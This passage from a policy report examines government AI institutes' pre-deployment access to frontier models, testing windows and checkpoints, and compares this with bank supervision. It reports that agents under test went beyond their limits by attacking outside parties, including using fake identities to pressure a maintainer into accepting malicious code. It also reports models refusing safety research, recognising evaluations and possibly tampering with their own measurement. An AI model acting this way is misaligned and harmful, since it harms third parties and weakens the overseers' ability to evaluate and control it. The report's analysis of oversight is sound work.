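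The other developers are harder to place on the scale. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister said in evidence to Parliament on 8 July that AISI had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This does not establish whether Google DeepMind's models came with filters off or in a helpful-only version. The minister's list did not include xAI or Meta. CAISI has an agreement with xAI, but NIST has not said whether xAI is among the developers that supply models with reduced safeguards.

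Access is not assured for every model, even from the three companies on the list. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Trump administration had also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, but reportedly dropped the request by October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

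It is unclear whether either institute has ever held the weights of a closed model or fine-tuned one. The September 2025 accounts mention neither, though both companies had good reason to show how much they had given. This suggests but does not prove that those collaborations did not include such access. The institutes do have the weights of models that developers publish. In 2026 they jointly tested the cyber capabilities of one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3. They can therefore examine Kimi K3 in ways that they may not be able to examine the more capable American models.

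AISI could probably make use of deeper access. It has published work since 2025 on "white box control", which involves looking inside a model for signs of misbehaviour, so the obstacle to deeper access isn't simply a lack of interest or expertise.

### The security objection, and RUSI's reply

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it increases both what thieves could steal and the number of places they could steal it from. Model weights are very expensive to develop, and anyone who copies them can run the model without safeguards. Theft has also become more dangerous as models have grown more capable. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra capable of finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems without a human directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company's response included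 stricter isolation and encryption of the model's checkpoints. A developer taking such precautions is unlikely to want another copy on a government server.

Lesser forms of access carry risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that records of successful jailbreaks could help criminals if they leaked. An evaluator that works with several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and both institutes work with direct competitors. Providing access also takes staff time. OpenAI had to do "bespoke work" to give AISI its special configurations, which presumably took engineers away from other work.

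The fear of leaks has some basis. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a better reason to avoid sending out copies with weak controls than to deny a few government testers a supervised connection.

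Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, aims to make this debate more specific. It came out of workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and its main tool is a matrix of types of access against types of risk. The risk is high where the access is the main thing that makes an attack possible, medium where it helps substantially, and low where it contributes indirectly.

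Every type of access in the matrix carries some risk. Ordinary querying carries a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of theft, because a rival can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change them, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest type overall, with a high risk of someone removing safeguards or planting hidden behaviour.

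These ratings leave out how much risk a developer already accepts. Millions of customers can query a public model, so letting an institute query it adds very little risk. Access to a helpful-only model adds more, because the public doesn't have it. The risk that fine-tuning introduces hidden behaviour is serious if testers can alter the model that customers will use, but much smaller if they work on an isolated copy that the developer later deletes.

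Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. They suggest guarding against theft by letting evaluators work with weights inside a secure enclave, a computing environment from which nobody can export the model. Fine-tuning would take place in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. Login details would expire automatically, developers would log and review evaluators' sessions, and evaluators would undergo security screening. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report breaches. The developer would be responsible for most of the technical controls, and both sides would share responsibility for most of the others.

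They also want the field to agree on a vocabulary, and suggest using Charnock and colleagues' three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. The lowest might suit a minor update, the middle one a significant jump in capabilities, and the highest a model whose release depends on the evaluation. The middle level includes both classifier responses and fine-tuning, so Anthropic's 2025 collaboration covered only part of it. They would then develop shared standards for granting and revoking access, followed by a system for learning from incidents and revising the matrix.

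Under these proposals, a developer could give evaluators deep access without handing over a copy of the model, but the tools are less convenient. Charnock and colleagues, who are sympathetic to wider access, say that tools such as secure enclaves still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Session logging is another problem, because a developer that reviews everything an evaluator does will learn what the tests are. A commercial evaluator might tolerate that, but it would be a serious problem for a government whose tests use classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers. Such a government would want the model in its own secure environment, where the developer would have less control.

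RUSI designed the framework for evaluation companies and independent researchers and left access by government regulators outside its scope, so it fits two government institutes imperfectly. Google funded the project. The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. The framework may be most useful to the institutes as a list of conditions to offer a reluctant developer.

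### AISI's testing incident of July 2026

The RUSI report focused on what people might do with access to a model and mostly set aside what a model might do by itself. Two months after the report came out, models that AISI was testing took actions against real people and organisations.

The evaluation was routine. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had given the AI agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

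AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases whether the action succeeded had depended on a person being vigilant.

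The figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five, but this is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual, and some of the task instructions were faulty, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task by the intended route. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since in other runs an agent went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

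AISI stressed that the agents had used internet access it had deliberately given them, and that no model had broken out of its sandbox. Nobody had told the agents not to use that access against outsiders. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks quickly enough as models improved. The failure is awkward for an institute that asks companies to trust it with their most dangerous models, though developers and private evaluators had similar incidents around the same time.

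The incident also exposed a weakness in communication. On 3 August, six days after the alert, AISI told OpenAI about the two actions by its model (OpenAI, 2026). The company then promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly each side must report an incident. It is reasonable to settle these things in advance, but stricter review of requests could make it slower or harder for AISI to get the configurations it needs.

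AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. About two months later, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them.

These changes mostly concern the model's surroundings, and an institute can still test with the filters off. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra this way. It has also studied the same kind of misconduct in simulations. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

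## How long the institutes have, and at what stage

Deep access to a model is much less useful if an institute gets it only a few days before launch. The most detailed public figures cover three Anthropic models released between September 2025 and February 2026. AISI spent between three working days and about a week on each, and CAISI had about a week at a time with two of them. Some private evaluators have had three weeks or more with other companies' models.

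### What the testing window measures

The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release. It is usually longer than the testing itself, because evaluators also have to connect the model to their tools and write up their findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, first received a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch, and spent three weeks evaluating it. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published testing times that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked.

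An institute also has less time to influence the release than the full window, because the company decides to launch in advance and needs time to act on bad news. If testers report a serious flaw the night before the release, they have met the deadline, but the company must either postpone at great inconvenience or launch with a known flaw.

Continuing work with a company is separate from the time an institute has to test a particular model. AISI spent months in 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards, and both institutes worked with Anthropic for about a year. A company can truthfully describe a year of collaboration even if the institute had its newest model for only three days. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would not be a testing window in this sense, since they end when trusted partners receive the model.

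### The published figures

Most of the figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The table includes private evaluators where they offer a useful comparison.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported | First access to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September | 7 days |
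| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days of testing from 13 November | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days of testing | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week for biology, one week for cyber | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | AISI | None before release | None |
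| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days, 2–9 April | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed | Over 3 weeks and up to 5 weeks of access | Unclear |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks of access | Unclear |

Charnock and colleagues describe AISI's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one place and one week in another. Both may be right, because the window was seven days but AISI had to finish early enough for its findings to appear in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic acknowledged there that AISI had supplied the findings "on fairly short notice", and AISI called its work preliminary.

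Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that AISI had eight days with the model. Those days began on a Thursday. If they were consecutive, they included six working days and ended on 20 November, leaving one working day before the model's launch on a Monday.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the shortest time, three working days. This covers only AISI's tests for misalignment, which concentrated on whether the model would sabotage safety research. Anthropic says the two institutes also assessed the model's weapons-related and cyber abilities and its safeguards. Other AISI teams may have had more or less time. CAISI's two one-week windows could have been the same week.

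Less has been published about access to OpenAI's and Google's models. miclchen's list, which runs to April 2026 and includes only models with a published duration, has no figure for either institute's work with those two companies. The best substitute is a 2025 survey in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before release. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. The Google and xAI answers are in the table.

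Those answers give the longest access, not what a typical evaluator got, and the institutes may not have been the evaluators who got the longest access. Still, they show that companies under the same competitive pressure as Anthropic can give evaluators long access before release.

Mythos 5.1 is the only case in the table where the window was zero. Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, and gave access to American testing bodies but not to AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's windows with earlier Claude models are therefore a poor guide to what it will get next time.

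### What testers can do in three days, or twenty

An institute can learn a good deal in a short time if its tests already exist. In three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, AISI compared it with two earlier models and found no sabotage of safety research. The new model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for its predecessors. It was also better at telling AISI's simulations from real use. Given two conversations, it picked the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

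CAISI spent a week on cyber testing of the same model. CAISI and other government bodies had the model attempt hundreds of challenges on its own, and also observed how well it helped human specialists with real tasks. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers.

AISI acknowledged that in its three days it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other route by which a misaligned model might cause harm. Its tests could also miss a model that misbehaves extremely rarely, or only when confident that it will not be caught. More time would allow more scenarios and a better chance of seeing rare misbehaviour. It would help less with a model that recognises tests, because catching one requires better tests.

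The usual benchmark for an adequate period is 20 business days, or about four weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls a period of at least that length appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Charnock and colleagues also put it at the long end of their scale for describing evaluators' access. They argue that with one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Three working days is 15% of the benchmark, and the six working days that AISI probably had with Opus 4.5 is 30%.

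AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is slightly more lenient. According to miclchen, it says that 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which suggests that an update to a familiar model might need less. Whether Opus 4.6 was such an update is debatable, and nobody could have known how novel it was without testing it. It scored almost exactly the same as Opus 4.5 on a standard test of software engineering, but 68.8% to Opus 4.5's 37.6% on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns.

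The length of a test strongly affects whether testers find a model's flaws. Neither institute publishes how many people work on a test or how long flaws take to find, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a flaw takes an average of 10 expert-days to find, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour of work. Four testers put in 12 expert-days over three working days, so the probability that they miss the flaw is exp(−12/10), or about 30%.

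The first row of the table below extends this example to longer tests. The second row shows the results if the team spends its first two days setting up, and the third shows them if the flaw is five times harder to find.

| Illustrative assumption | Missed after 3 working days | Missed after 6 | Missed after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 expert-days to find | 30% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 expert-days, after 2 days of setting up | 67% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
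| 50 expert-days to find | 79% | 62% | 20% |

Setup time barely affects the 20-day test but more than doubles the chance of failure in the three-day test. An institute therefore gains a lot in a short test by having its tools running before the model arrives. Even a 20-day test has a one-in-five chance of missing the harder flaw.

In this simple model, eight testers working for three days do as well as four working for six, so an institute could in principle make up for a short window with more staff. In practice, people who use the same methods tend to miss the same things, and some work has to happen in sequence. The assumption of a constant rate also fails for flaws that the team's methods cannot detect. Extra weeks help with those flaws only if the testers use the time to invent a new method.

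Tests with human participants take a minimum amount of time, however many staff an institute has. Anthropic gave experts three days to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus with Opus 4.6's help. Participants in the equivalent Opus 4.5 test had four days, and Anthropic warned that this may explain some of the difference between the two groups' results. An institute with three working days to run the same test would have no time left to mark the participants' work.

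### When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

Longer windows have a drawback for the evaluators too. Developers keep training a model until shortly before launch, so an institute that starts earlier tests a less finished model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change enough over 20 business days that the results poorly reflect the released version.

In all three Anthropic tests, AISI worked mainly on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Anthropic compared the Sonnet 4.5 checkpoint with the final model and found no significant differences in the behaviour that it or its outside testers had studied. There were some differences with Opus 4.5. AISI had reported that the Opus 4.5 checkpoint was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, and that it frequently refused to take part in safety research. The final Opus 4.5 model was somewhat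 more likely than the checkpoint to mention being tested and somewhat less likely to refuse.

Anthropic nevertheless expected AISI's main finding, the absence of sabotage, to hold for the final model, because it had seen no significant change in related behaviour. This inference is reasonable but relies on the company's comparison of the two versions. The assurance was better for Opus 4.6, because AISI itself confirmed that its findings appeared to fit the final model.

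Differences between checkpoints can matter even more for dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related tests and others on tests of cyber abilities or autonomous work. For its own assessment, it took the highest score any version achieved. An institute with only one checkpoint can't do this, and the version it receives may be weak in the subject it is testing.

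Anthropic faces the same trade-off as the institutes. It ran its slower biological tests, including those with human participants, on an earlier version of Opus 4.6, then used quick automated tests to check that the released model had similar abilities. Institutes could likewise spend most of the window on an early version and repeat the fastest tests on the final one. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

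### Findings that arrive after the decision

The time between an institute's report and the company's decision is harder to measure than the testing window, because companies rarely give a date for the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, decide which safety standard a model needs. Anthropic says it kept gathering evidence, including outside assessments, throughout that process for Opus 4.5. AISI's findings could therefore have influenced the decision, but if testing ended on 20 November, there was very little time left for that.

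To respond to a serious finding, the company might have to reproduce the problem, decide how bad it was, retrain the model or adjust a classifier, and ask the institute to test the fix. If the fix involved more training, the institute would be testing another new checkpoint.

An evaluator can also run out of time before it has anything firm to report. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Apollo thought that getting useful results would require substantial new experiments and a significant amount of time. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first got access.

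Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, including Apollo's warning that its testing should not count as evidence either way. But Anthropic launched the model without the experiments that Apollo, an evaluator it had chosen, considered necessary. A government institute in the same position would have had no more power to delay the launch.

The institutes can reasonably publish a report later than they give the developer their findings. In 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They had "a limited period" of access, according to a copy of their account on Longterm Wiki. They dated their technical report 19 November, four weeks after the release. They had already shared their findings with Anthropic, so the delay mattered more to outsiders trying to judge the release than to the company.

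### Use inside the company before release

The testing window ends at release, which makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers. But some risks begin earlier, when a company's own staff use new models to write code and run experiments, often giving the models access to sensitive systems and valuable data. A model prone to sabotaging research or weakening security could do so months before release.

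Anthropic put several early versions of Sonnet 4.5 into internal use during late-stage training. It describes "increasingly broad uptake as time went on", with staff widely using the model for ordinary engineering. To watch for problems, the company collected hundreds of observations from staff and had an older model check about 10% of the new model's actions in Anthropic's coding tool. It found that the new model occasionally took security-relevant actions, such as writing code with weaker protections than intended, but didn't try to hide them.

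AISI received Sonnet 4.5 a week before release, so Anthropic's staff were already using versions of it by then. This timing is especially a problem for AISI's later sabotage tests, which simulate a model working inside an AI company. The risk they address starts with internal use, but AISI had only days to run them at the end of development. Anthropic could still use the results to decide whether to restrict the model, but they came too late to inform its decision to start using it.

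Internal use of a model can affect its testing. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle have interfered with the measurement of its own abilities, but thought the risk was small in this case, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. Independent tests on an institute's own software are a useful check against this problem, provided they come early enough.

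Companies differ on whether outside testing finishes before their staff use a model widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment. xAI reported that all outside tests of Grok 4 finished before its staff began using the model widely. Both companies' answers are self-reported, and xAI did not name its evaluators, but if xAI's answer is right, outside testing this early is at least practicable.

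Release is also less clearly defined than it sounds. Anthropic drew on a pilot of Opus 4.6 with outside customers who had opted in, as well as on use by staff. For Mythos 5.1, release meant giving approved partners access. An agreement that promises an institute access "before release" therefore needs to specify which event counts as release. The start of broad internal use would be a better deadline for risks inside the company.

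### The case for short windows

Developers have a commercial reason to keep testing windows short. A finished model earns nothing until it is released, and a competitor may launch first. Supporting the evaluators also takes staff time. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap between Anthropic's releases at a month or two. If every model had to wait four weeks after completion, a company on that schedule would have a finished model waiting for a large part of the year.

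Testing delays a release much less if the institute starts before the model is finished. A window of 20 business days would have taken up 28 of the 73 calendar days between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but AISI could have spent most of that window testing while Anthropic completed its own training and tests. The long access that Google and xAI reported also suggests that a month of outside testing need not seriously disrupt a launch. Starting early still takes staff time, and the institute may spend it on a version the company later changes.

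The developers' better argument is that an institute builds on its earlier work. AISI had studied Opus 4.5 for signs of sabotage less than three months before it received Opus 4.6, and could compare the two directly. It had also built a simulated coding environment, and models struggled to tell its ordinary tasks from real ones. This preparation helps explain how AISI learned so much in three working days, and the illustration above shows how much a team gains when it has no setup to do.

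This argument works best when the new model resembles the old one. As models improve, they solve the existing tests too reliably for the results to be informative. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had reached this point on all its current cyber evaluations, and largely reached it on its automated tests for the most serious biological risks. The company relied more on expert judgment and studies with human participants instead, which are the slowest kinds of test. The institutes will increasingly need new tests too, and evaluators have little chance of building those in a few days.

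Developers can also say that testing continues after launch. A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards at any time, and CAISI found its best-known flaws in ChatGPT Agent after release. More recently, someone reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which CAISI researchers tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

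Cooperation after release is valuable, but it can only limit harm that may already have begun. It helps much less with a model whose weights are public, because users can keep running the old version. For those models, and for risks that arise inside the company, time before release matters more than cooperation afterwards.

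## What a bank must show its supervisor

American bank examiners follow a schedule set by Congress and don't need the bank's permission to begin. An AI developer, by contrast, decides how long an institute can have access to its model.

### The right to ask

The American power to examine banks dates from the National Bank Act of 1864 and is now section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code. It applies to national banks, whose supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. An OCC examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and may question its officers and agents under oath. The section doesn't list which documents examiners may see, so a bank would have difficulty arguing that it can withhold a draft loss forecast or a committee's minutes.

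Examiners can also follow an inquiry into a bank's affiliates. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day under the section. That is trivial for a large group, but the bank could also lose its charter over the refusal.

Section 1820 of the same title requires supervisors to carry out a full on-site examination of every bank with federal deposit insurance at least once every 12 months. The supervisors are the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund. The interval is 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets if it is well run, has plenty of capital and is not under a formal order. The section also lets supervisors take sworn testimony on anything to do with a bank's affairs or ownership.

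The OCC keeps the largest banks under "continuous supervision" because an annual visit would be too slow. A team of examiners works on the same bank all year, looking at one subject after another. The team writes to the bank after each targeted examination and combines the results in an annual report. Examiners who spend years with one bank may become too comfortable with it, or start hoping for a job there. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, describes a one-year restriction on senior examiners taking such jobs.

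The banks pay for their examinations through fees, which the law does not treat as government money. Unlike CAISI's parent agency, the OCC therefore doesn't have to ask Congress for its budget.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has similar powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 165 lets it send a bank a written notice demanding any information or documents that the PRA reasonably needs for its work. Section 166 lets it obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy or consulting firm, at the bank's expense. The PRA can appoint the skilled person itself or have the bank hire one that the PRA approves. A court can punish a bank that ignores an information notice as if the bank were in contempt, and knowingly giving the PRA false information is a crime.

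All of these powers depend on the supervisor knowing what to ask for. The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 therefore requires a bank to be open and cooperative, and to tell the PRA anything the PRA would reasonably expect to know. A bank that discovers a serious fault in its own risk model must report it without being asked. The OCC relies more on encouragement. When it decides what a bank must do about a problem, it gives weight to whether the bank found and disclosed the problem first.

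### Internal risk assessments

British banks must write the most explicit version of this document, the internal capital adequacy assessment. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Each bank must identify its own risks, estimate what they could cost in a severe downturn, and work out how much capital it needs to survive. It must review the assessment at least once a year, and its board is responsible for it.

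The PRA then reviews the assessment, more often for banks whose failure would do more damage. It challenges the assumptions, compares them with those of similar banks, and sets a capital requirement for that bank on top of the general minimum. A bank that understates its risks may therefore face a higher requirement than its own figures suggested.

American examiners see comparable material, including a bank's loss forecasts, the grades it gives its own loans and the models behind both. They see it at least at every full examination, and throughout the year at the largest banks. If the OCC thinks a bank has too little capital for its risks, it can set a minimum for that bank. It must first explain the proposed figure and let the bank respond.

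The OCC can set a higher capital minimum for a bank before losses occur. Its enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), lists as one ground a specific risk that will begin to materialise in the near future and push the bank's capital below 8% of its assets. The OCC must have objective facts to support that prediction and must already have issued a formal finding on the subject. It needs fresh internal approval to keep the higher minimum for more than 18 months.

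### Governance records

The statutes don't set a separate schedule for governance records. Examiners can ask for them at any examination. While a formal finding is open, examiners normally check at least quarterly how well the board is overseeing the repair.

Internal audit is especially useful to examiners. An examiner who has rated a bank's auditors satisfactory must rely substantially on their work when checking whether the bank has fixed a problem. This saves effort, but it's safe only if examiners have read enough of the auditors' earlier work to know how good it is.

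The records also feed into the bank's ratings, which include a grade for management. Under a 2023 OCC framework, "persistent weaknesses" could expose a bank to restrictions. These could include three years of management ratings of 3 or worse, on a scale where 5 is worst, or three or more poor assessments of its risk management over the same period (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The framework was an appendix to the OCC's enforcement manual, but the August 2026 edition has no such appendix.

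Legal advice is the hardest governance record for a supervisor to get. A bank that shows its lawyer's memo to an outsider ordinarily risks losing the privilege that keeps the memo out of court, and anyone suing the bank could then demand it. Congress removed this risk for material given to banking supervisors. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Regulations governing insured depository institutions*, the bank keeps the privilege against everyone else.

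Lawyers disagree about whether an examiner can insist on seeing the memo. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. Section 1828(x) doesn't settle the matter, since it covers only what happens after a bank has handed something over. British law is clearer and more favourable to the bank, because section 413 of the 2000 Act lets it withhold privileged documents from the PRA.

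### Risk staff

American examiners can talk to a bank's risk managers, credit reviewers and auditors as part of their ordinary work, and they rarely need to put them under oath. If they suspect misconduct, or need documents from outside the bank, the OCC can open a formal investigation and issue subpoenas. A witness who lies under oath in that investigation can face criminal penalties.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must approve a large bank's chief risk officer before they start work, because the role is a "senior management function". The PRA can interview candidates and refuse them. Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities, so that after a failure the PRA can identify who was responsible for preventing it and take action against that person as well as the bank.

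The PRA expects the chief risk officer to be independent of the business units whose risks they assess. In regular meetings, the supervisor hears about the bank from someone who has no sales target. This account may still be incomplete, since the bank pays the chief risk officer's salary. Supervisors therefore compare it with the minutes and audit reports, to which they also have access.

### From an examiner's request to an order

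Suppose an American bank has put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. If interest rates rise, the bonds will lose value, and the bank will be in trouble if many customers withdraw at once. An OCC examiner asks for the bank's forecasts of how a rise would affect it, the papers that went to its risk committee, and the latest audit of the forecasting model. The examiner doesn't need a subpoena to get them. The forecasts assume that customers hardly ever leave, and the auditors have already objected to this.

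The examiner can now issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), the standard formal finding in American bank supervision. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) allows an MRA if a practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has done material harm to the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A substantive violation of banking law is enough on its own. In the example, the harm is reasonably foreseeable because interest rates often rise.

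The finding goes to the board and management in writing, under five headings: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. The examiner must not write "we recommend" or "the board should", because either phrase would make the corrective action sound optional, but also must not prescribe in detail how to carry it out. Management has to name the person responsible. If it can't say during the examination what it will do, it has 30 days from receiving the letter to tell the OCC.

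Examiners follow up at least quarterly unless a more senior official approves another schedule. When the bank reports that it has rebuilt its forecasts, they check that the new forecasts work before closing the finding. If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC will generally seek a memorandum of understanding, which for a bank is an enforcement measure. AI institutes use the same name for the agreements that give them access.

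A cease-and-desist order comes next if the practice is now likely to cause material harm or already has. The OCC tries to present a proposed order within 180 days of starting the examination that showed one was necessary. Examiners check compliance within 90 days of clearing the bank's action plan, or within 120 days of the order if it doesn't call for a plan.

| OCC measure | When it applies | Public? | If the bank does nothing |
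|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too minor for a formal finding | No | No penalty for ignoring it |
| Matter requiring attention | Reasonably expected or actual material harm, or a substantive violation | No | The OCC may escalate |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank has not corrected a finding in time | Usually not | A formal order may follow |
| Cease-and-desist order | Likely or actual material harm, or a substantive violation | Generally yes | Court enforcement and fines; a wilful violation is grounds for the government to take over the bank |

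The OCC can skip steps when the danger is urgent, and it moves faster against large banks. The PRA has a comparable final step. Section 55M of the 2000 Act lets it impose requirements on a bank, for example to stop taking on a certain kind of business.

### Who else may see what the supervisor sees

A bank can be this open partly because its supervisor has to keep its secrets. An American examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, can commit a federal offence under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*. When banking agencies share data with the competition authorities for a merger review, the U.S. Code also requires the recipients to keep it confidential. In Britain, section 348 of the 2000 Act restricts disclosure of what the PRA learns about a firm, and breaching it is a crime.

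The secrecy also applies to banks, so a bank under a non-public memorandum of understanding generally may not tell anyone that the memorandum exists. One reason is that a bank can fail because depositors fear it will, so publicizing a correctable weakness could do more harm than the weakness itself.

The protection is weaker in court. American judges recognise a "bank examination privilege", which shields supervisors' opinions and recommendations from people suing a bank. State laws vary widely, however. Delaware treats confidential supervisory information as the property of its banking commissioner, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*. A Michigan court held in 1934 that a secrecy law did not stop state officers from testifying.

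Congress also let the OCC use publicity to pressure banks. Under section 481, if a bank has not followed the OCC's recommendations to the agency's satisfaction within 120 days, the OCC may publish its examination report on the bank after giving 90 days' notice.

Because so much is kept secret, outsiders can rarely tell whether supervisors are doing their job, and they usually find out only when a bank fails.

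### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies with over $200 billion in assets at its peak, failed on 10 March 2023. It had bought large amounts of long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the day before it closed. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, as quoted by beSpacific.

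The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, had found many problems before the bank failed. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave the Senate a chronology soon after the failure. In late 2021, supervisors issued six findings about whether the bank could meet withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued three more, about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. They lowered the bank's management rating that summer, and in November they issued a finding on interest-rate risk. The bank also had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022.

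Barr then led a review of what had gone wrong, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published on 28 April. It listed the bank's own directors and managers first among the causes. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they identified problems, they failed to make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the California Credit Union League's account of the review. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding about the bank's risk management, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

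The 31 warnings are good evidence that access to records and staff can uncover weaknesses but doesn't make anyone act on them. More access would probably have helped little in 2022, because the supervisors already had most of the relevant facts. They lacked a sense of urgency, and perhaps a clear idea of which of the 31 warnings described problems that could make the bank fail. In September 2023, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* recommended new guidance for supervisors on balancing forward-looking risks with financial indicators.

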